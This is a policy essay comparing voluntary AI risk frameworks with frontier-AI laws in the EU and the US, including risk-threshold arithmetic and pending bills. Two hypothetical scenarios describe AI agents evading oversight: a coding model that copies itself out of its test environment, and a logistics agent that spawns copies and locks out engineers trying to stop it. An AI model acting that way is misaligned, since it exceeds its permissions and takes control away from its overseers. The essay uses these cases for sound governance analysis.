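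The result can be a capability threshold or a risk threshold. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure. A risk threshold describes how likely and severe the harm may be, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills thousands.

Testers can check a capability more directly than a risk, but capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few approved laboratories can use it. A risk threshold is based on the harm itself, but estimates for rare disasters are so uncertain that they may give a wide range instead of a clear cutoff. Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds can include an unstated risk tolerance. A company that permits one ability and forbids another has decided how much risk to accept, even if it never gives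 a number.

CBRN weapons are one of their three case studies, along with models that deceive evaluators and AI-generated misinformation. An invented example shows how a risk threshold for biological weapons could lead to a capability threshold. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 0.001 expected attacks per year, or one every thousand years. Analysts believe that 20 novices a year would attempt an attack, and that 1% of those who mastered the laboratory work would go on to carry one out. The largest acceptable increase in each novice's chance of mastering that work is then:

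0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.01) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

If there were really 100 such novices, the same increase would produce five times the tolerated risk. The government could allow for this by lowering the limit to 0.1 percentage points, which would add a margin of safety. The Berkeley profile recommends considering such a margin between the worst plausible failure and the unacceptable level, like those engineers use in other fields.

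A larger margin makes the limit harder to test. Even if novices never succeeded without the model, ruling out a success rate above 0.1% with its help would require about 3,000 of them to try and all fail. Companies are unlikely to run such a trial and would probably have to use a cruder warning sign, such as whether the model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure.

Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. This makes sense for irreversible harm, though it will sometimes delay a model that would have been safe and useful. They recommend thresholds for some outcomes but call their work a template and don't draw explicit red lines. Their definition of intolerable risk also includes inequality and "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". It would be much harder to agree on thresholds for these than for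 deaths.

### One model under both versions

Suppose a company plans to train a coding agent called Osprey with 27 times the computing power used for its predecessor. The company will use Osprey internally for a few months, then publish the weights.

Osprey is dangerous in two ways that the company doesn't know about. A version with nine times the predecessor's computing power could already guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. At full size, Osprey sometimes copies itself out of its test environment to keep working on a task.

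The company follows its guidance honestly but does nothing beyond it. The table compares what could happen if it used only the AI RMF, without NIST's Generative AI Profile, with what could happen if it added the Berkeley profile.

| Step | AI RMF alone | With the Berkeley profile | Could the decision differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List uses and harms (Map 1.1) | Software work; faulty code | Also weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse | Yes, on what to test |
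| Set a tolerance (Map 1.5) | Any limit the company chooses | A threshold for catastrophes, ideally with a margin | Yes, if the threshold is strict |
| Train (Manage 1.3) | One run at full size | Runs at 3, 9 and 27 times, with tests after each | Yes, on whether to start the last run |
| Test (Measure 1.1) | Tests for faulty code | Red-team tests for weapons help and self-replication | Yes, on whether to investigate further |
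| Rate the harm (Map 5.1) | Low, from the predecessor's record | High or very high, even if the likelihood is uncertain | Yes, on which risks come first |
| Decide whether to proceed (Manage 1.1) | Proceed, since Osprey works and seems within tolerance | Stop if Osprey crosses the threshold | Only if the threshold is strict enough |
| Release (Manage 2.4) | Publish the weights as planned | Give limited access first and publish only once confident | Yes, on when to publish |

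The two versions already differ at the first step. A thoughtful team could list biological weapons under the AI RMF alone, since Map 1.1 includes negative impacts on society. But a team building a coding tool might well overlook them, and nothing later in the process would correct the omission.

By following the Berkeley profile, the company could discover the virus problem after the second training run, before paying for the largest one. But training each version from scratch would take 39 units of computing power instead of 27, or 44% more. A company racing its competitors may be reluctant to spend the extra money, though it could sell the smaller models.

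Whether to proceed depends more on the company than on the guidance. Even with both test results, its managers could reason that few novices would ever obtain the virus, conclude that the probability of a catastrophe isn't "substantial", and continue. The Berkeley profile makes managers much more likely to know about the danger, but it can't ensure that they act on it.

Staged release would probably help most with the virus, because the company can't recall published weights. It would help less with self-replication, since Osprey could copy itself during the months of internal use. The profile suggests arranging for the data centre's operator to cut power to the hardware on request. That would stop Osprey only if no copy had reached another computer.

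### Whether a voluntary profile can change behaviour

There is little evidence that frontier developers use the Berkeley profile, and none seems to have said publicly that it does. Its authors tested it retrospectively on existing models, which can show whether the advice is workable but not whether any company follows it.

Some company practices resemble the profile, but this doesn't show that the companies followed it, because Barrett and colleagues based part of it on what OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face were already doing. The resemblance can also be superficial. Barrett and colleagues note that xAI released Grok-1 in stages before publishing the weights, as the profile recommends, but they don't know what safety tests the company ran between stages.

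The advice on thresholds has had limited success at best. Eleven months after version 1.1, none of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues scored had stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. The profile may be more useful to outside evaluators and regulators, who are also part of its intended audience. A companion document links the profile's advice to international standards and the EU's AI Act.

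The profile narrows a company's freedom to set its own risk tolerance in principle but not in practice. Thresholds should reflect "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks" as well as the company's own views. The firm in the earlier example, which had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, could consult outsiders, set its threshold at 1 in 500, and carry on. Critics could say it had ignored the spirit of the profile, but it would face no penalty.

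In reply, Barrett and colleagues describe the profile as "soft law", meaning norms that developers have reasons to follow and that regulators can later turn into binding rules. They also argue that if such practices become normal, companies can compete without cutting back on safety. That is plausible once most rivals have adopted the practices, but the first company to do so is still at a disadvantage.

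Their *Actionable Guidance* also appeals to a company's concern for its reputation, sales and liabilities, though that concern has the limits described earlier.

In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, members of the Berkeley group argue that standards should include criteria for unacceptable risk, that compliance should be mandatory for developers rather than voluntary, and that regulators should have the authority and resources to enforce it. The profile could supply much of the text for such rules, but the regulator would still have to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

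## General frameworks or separate rules for frontier AI

Before a regulator could enforce standards like Berkeley's, a legislature would have to decide who must follow them. It could include catastrophic risk in general rules for everyone who builds or uses AI, or create separate frontier rules for extreme risks that apply only to developers of the most capable models. The choice also determines which officials check compliance and whether anyone is responsible for a dangerous model from a small company.

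### Three regimes already in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines a general framework with separate rules for frontier AI. Most of it regulates uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but one chapter puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Stelling and colleagues explain that these providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to frontier developers.

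| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with general-purpose models above 10²⁵ training operations, or that the Commission designates | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Nearly the same as California's larger group |
| Risks listed | CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | CBRN, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, evading control | Nearly the same as California |
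| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
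| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

None of these laws caps the probability of a catastrophe. Under the EU Code, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and should not go ahead with a model that fails them. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed the ban.

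A company can largely satisfy the EU and California rules with one document. METR (2025) published a sample company framework that draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on California's SB 53. METR doesn't believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could come close to meeting both sets of rules and still run risks that METR considers too high.

There is little evidence yet on whether such laws make companies safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, the leading European developer, last on safety, despite the EU's lead in regulation. But the ranking doesn't fairly test the AI Act, because the Act binds any company that offers a covered model in the EU, including top-ranked Anthropic, and the index came out a month before the Commission could impose fines.

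### The case for separate rules

The argument for a dedicated regime rests on four premises:

1. Only a few developers create extreme risks.
2. Organisations that deploy AI can't manage those risks.
3. Voluntary risk tolerances fail when outsiders would bear the harm.
4. Checking frontier models takes specialists.

If all four are true, governments should put binding duties on the few developers and employ specialists to enforce them.

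Few companies can build the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. This is most true when a dangerous ability first appears, because only a company with enormous resources is likely to develop it first, and becomes less true as others catch up. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. Raman and colleagues add that smaller, specialised tools may also cause significant harm.

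The premise about deployers is mostly true for misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes five safeguards: filtering the training data, further training to make a model safer, evaluation before release, monitoring, and control over who gets access. A deployer can generally apply only the last two, and only to its own users. The premise is weaker for agents, because the deployer often decides which passwords and tools an agent gets and when a person must approve its actions.

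Voluntary risk tolerances tend to fail for extreme risks because a developer would bear only a small part of the losses. This supports binding rules, but they need not be separate from a general framework. The AI Act has extra rules for the largest models, much as traffic law binds all drivers and has extra rules for petrol tankers.

A dedicated office could concentrate scarce specialists instead of spreading them across agencies that mostly do other work, but it wouldn't by itself increase the number of specialists. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the US government must start rebuilding its expertise now.

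Members of Congress also disagree about where these specialists should work. *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (Nextgov, 2025) describes a bill that would have the Energy secretary develop a permanent system for evaluating advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would give the job to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. Under a third plan, reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure duties. Passing parts of all three would scatter the expertise again.

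### The case for one general framework

Supporters of a general framework can point out that thresholds based on computing power quickly become outdated. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2028, and after that developers could reproduce it without crossing the American threshold. As chips got cheaper, more companies would also cross the threshold with models that were ordinary by then.

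Regulators need to be able to cover models below a threshold as well as exempt models above it. The EU can designate individual models that fall below its threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a power to raise the thresholds but mentions none to lower them. Officials could therefore exempt models that had become ordinary, but they might be unable to cover dangerous models that had become cheap enough to fall below the thresholds.

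Revenue is an even worse measure of danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as "large" only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory could raise $10 billion from investors and use its models only for its own research. If neither it nor its affiliates sold anything, it would have to report critical safety incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo annual audits.

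General frameworks avoid the problem of deciding who should be covered mainly because they are voluntary. NIST's AI RMF can apply to a bakery without burdening it, since the bakery can ignore it. A legal duty to test whether AI systems help with biological weapons would need a limit on who it covers, or even a bakery with a chatbot would have to do the testing.

Raman and colleagues make a better argument for general rules. They expect the most likely insidious risks to come from many AI systems acting in combination in critical domains, where they could do harm even if every model had passed its developer's tests. That argument applies less to a fast catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that a single model could make possible.

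Both a single framework and two separate ones can leave gaps. If one agency regulates models and another regulates hospitals, each may assume that the other has checked a hospital's new AI agent. But the AI RMF, a single framework meant to cover everything, still left out weapons and loss of control. An explicit rule about who checks what would probably help more than merging the frameworks.

General standards also reach far more organisations, many of which already have staff who know how to use them. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) argues that longstanding security practices already address the recent AI breaches. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents partly supports this, because NIST, NSA and CISA based it on NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and incident response guide. But good network security would not stop a model from explaining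 to a novice how to grow a virus.

Frontier rules may not spread if governments keep them secret, as the White House did in August 2026 with its framework for testing frontier models. Small developers can't follow advice they aren't allowed to read, though some secrecy about weapons tests is sensible.

### A cheap model with open weights

Suppose a start-up with $30 million in revenue trains a model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights. More efficient methods make the model as good as the best models of two years earlier, including at guiding novices through laboratory work.

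The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, and the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover systemic-risk duties. In the United States, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover the start-up, because it used less than half of 10²⁶ operations. Following the AI RMF or the Berkeley profile would be voluntary.

General rules for users would do little here, since a terrorist who downloaded the weights would ignore them. The best time to act is before the start-up publishes the weights, when only it can act. The case therefore supports a special duty on developers, based on what a model can do rather than its training cost.

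Testing every model thoroughly would be wasteful, because most would be harmless. Raman and colleagues describe computing power as a common initial way to identify models that need more scrutiny. A regulator could set a low compute threshold, require a short screening test for models above it, and reserve expensive tests for those with worrying results. Developers below the threshold could still avoid testing, and foreign developers might publish their models' weights despite the rules.

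### An agent made dangerous by its deployer

Suppose a logistics company rents a model that passed all its developer's tests and uses it as an agent. The company gives the agent administrator passwords and a payment account, removes human approvals to save time, and tells it to keep deliveries moving whatever happens. During an outage, the agent rents more servers, starts copies of itself and locks out the engineers who try to stop it.

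SB 53 and the RAISE Act put no duties on the logistics company, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the logistics company used none. The model's developer might have anticipated the danger in general, but it could not have known about the passwords or the missing approvals.

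General guidance works better for switching systems off, because the AI RMF's advice on this applies to deployers too. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or test capable agents, but say they may also apply to deployers. In its draft guidance on misuse, NIST also gave a role to other companies in the supply chain.

All this advice is voluntary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, but the logistics company made the agent dangerous, and a rule that bound only OpenAI would not cover what the company did.

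### Do frontier rules favour large firms?

Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small developer's spending. Suppose audits, reports and extra staff cost $20 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's highest tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, and a developer at that threshold would spend 0.6% of that amount on compliance. For a developer that spent $1 billion on AI over the same period, the share would be 6%.

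The bill reduces this problem by requiring the most expensive checks only of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue as well as the $10 billion in AI spending. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), counts money for security and evaluation as AI spending, so a company's safety work also moves it towards the stricter tier. The effect is probably small for companies of that size.

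Large companies could still benefit in other ways. They usually help write technical standards, and they could present an official audit to customers as an endorsement. A pause on development could also preserve the current leaders' advantage. These are good reasons to keep companies from controlling the standards, but they don't justify letting small developers release dangerous models.

### Rules that depend on missing tests

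The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes a more practical objection in its comments on OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework. It says the most important requirements depend on evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors that don't yet exist. The institute warns that putting these in place would take years, but OpenAI's plan covers the work in single sentences.

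This is a strong argument against fining a company for failing a test that nobody has designed, but a much weaker one against process rules such as incident reporting. A general framework would have the same problem, because its users need the same metrics.

### Laws that rely on standards

Legislators can also combine the two approaches by setting a duty in law and leaving the technical details to a standard, which experts can update without waiting for a new law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement.

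A law that relies on a standard has the same gaps as the standard. For example, a developer that incorporated the current AI RMF would still choose its own risk tolerance. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* suggests building on the AI RMF to fill such gaps. NIST or the Frontier Model Forum would first agree on priorities for frontier developers, and a detailed catalogue of safeguards would follow. A law that referred to such a catalogue would set requirements that an auditor could check.

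Some state laws instead reward companies for following NIST's frameworks. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI, as originally passed, offered a similar defence to companies that followed the AI RMF.

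Such protection gives companies a reason to adopt voluntary guidance. It is probably reasonable for everyday harms, but it would be risky for catastrophes. A firm could set a very lenient risk tolerance, stay within it, and claim the protection because it had followed the framework. Under the Generative AI Profile, it wouldn't have to consider loss of control. Legislators could avoid this by protecting only companies that meet a standard with a fixed limit on catastrophic risk, but no such standard exists yet.

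### What would happen to state laws

Congress seems not to have passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, partly because members disagree about whether federal law should override state laws, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a new attempt in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A safety group objected that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

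The FRONTIER Act came out a month later. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the act targets. States could still regulate deployers and users, so they could write rules for the logistics company.

The FRONTIER Act would be stricter in several respects than the state laws it would displace. Its ordinary fines run to $1 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft, and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. SB 53 treats an agent's evasion of its developer as a critical incident under narrower conditions than the FRONTIER Act does.

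The Commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day.

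The weakest part of the bill is its test for acceptable risk, which would replace the company's risk tolerance with a public but very permissive standard. Private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess whether a very large developer's precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". If a verifier compared expected values, a model expected to bring $600 billion in benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, because the expected loss would be only $500 billion.

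Developers would also choose their own verifiers. To address this, the bill would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether the verifiers remain independent. A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would start with government examiners and add private verifiers only once the market for them could resist capture by the industry. That approach is safer if the government can hire enough examiners.

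According to Stan, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would require companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state laws. Companies could challenge a blocked release in court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the tests. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, so it was unclear how fully the bill would cover loss of control. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Reed's office, describes an earlier Senate plan that also covered only frontier models and listed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

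In a letter to the Senate that month, ARI and more than a dozen other organisations asked for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls for a single federal law to replace state laws, arguing that a patchwork is costly and confusing. Both positions have merit. Developers sell the same model in every state, so 50 sets of rules would add little safety for the cost. But state laws are the only binding frontier rules in the United States, and Congress could replace them with something weaker.

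Londono was responding to Senator Maria Cantwell, whose plan comes closest to a general law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles that cover both catastrophic risks and other AI harms.

### From a ban to hazard levels

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than any of these plans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine reported in November that it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development, and argued that it would criminalise existing AI.

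A ban on superintelligence makes sense if nobody can control it, because no audit or fine would then be enough. A ban also removes the need to agree on an acceptable probability of disaster. But regulators would have to define superintelligence before anyone built it, and a definition based on precursor traits would raise the same disputes as other capability thresholds.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, calls for a common scale of AI hazards, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would have six months to agree on the scale. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards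 for each level. The document names no author, which makes its political support hard to judge.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank examiners do at large financial institutions. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still in development. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions.

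This proposal combines the two approaches better than most. A public scale could serve general frameworks as well as frontier rules, since a hospital could ask a vendor for a model's hazard level without running its own tests. It could also cover the start-up's cheap model, if the required safeguards applied to every model at a given level. But the examiners would visit only the most advanced developers, and the proposal doesn't explain who would rate everyone else's models.

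Six months also looks optimistic for defining levels for loss of control, which has no agreed metrics, especially at the pace of NIST's revision of the AI RMF. The agencies could start with biological weapons and cyberattacks, where tests are more developed, and publish provisional levels for loss of control.

Penalties are the least developed part of the proposal. They appear under a heading on defence AI, where the proposal says companies could face civil liability for knowingly concealing serious risks or recklessly disregarding warning signs. It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored its examiners but had no defence contracts.
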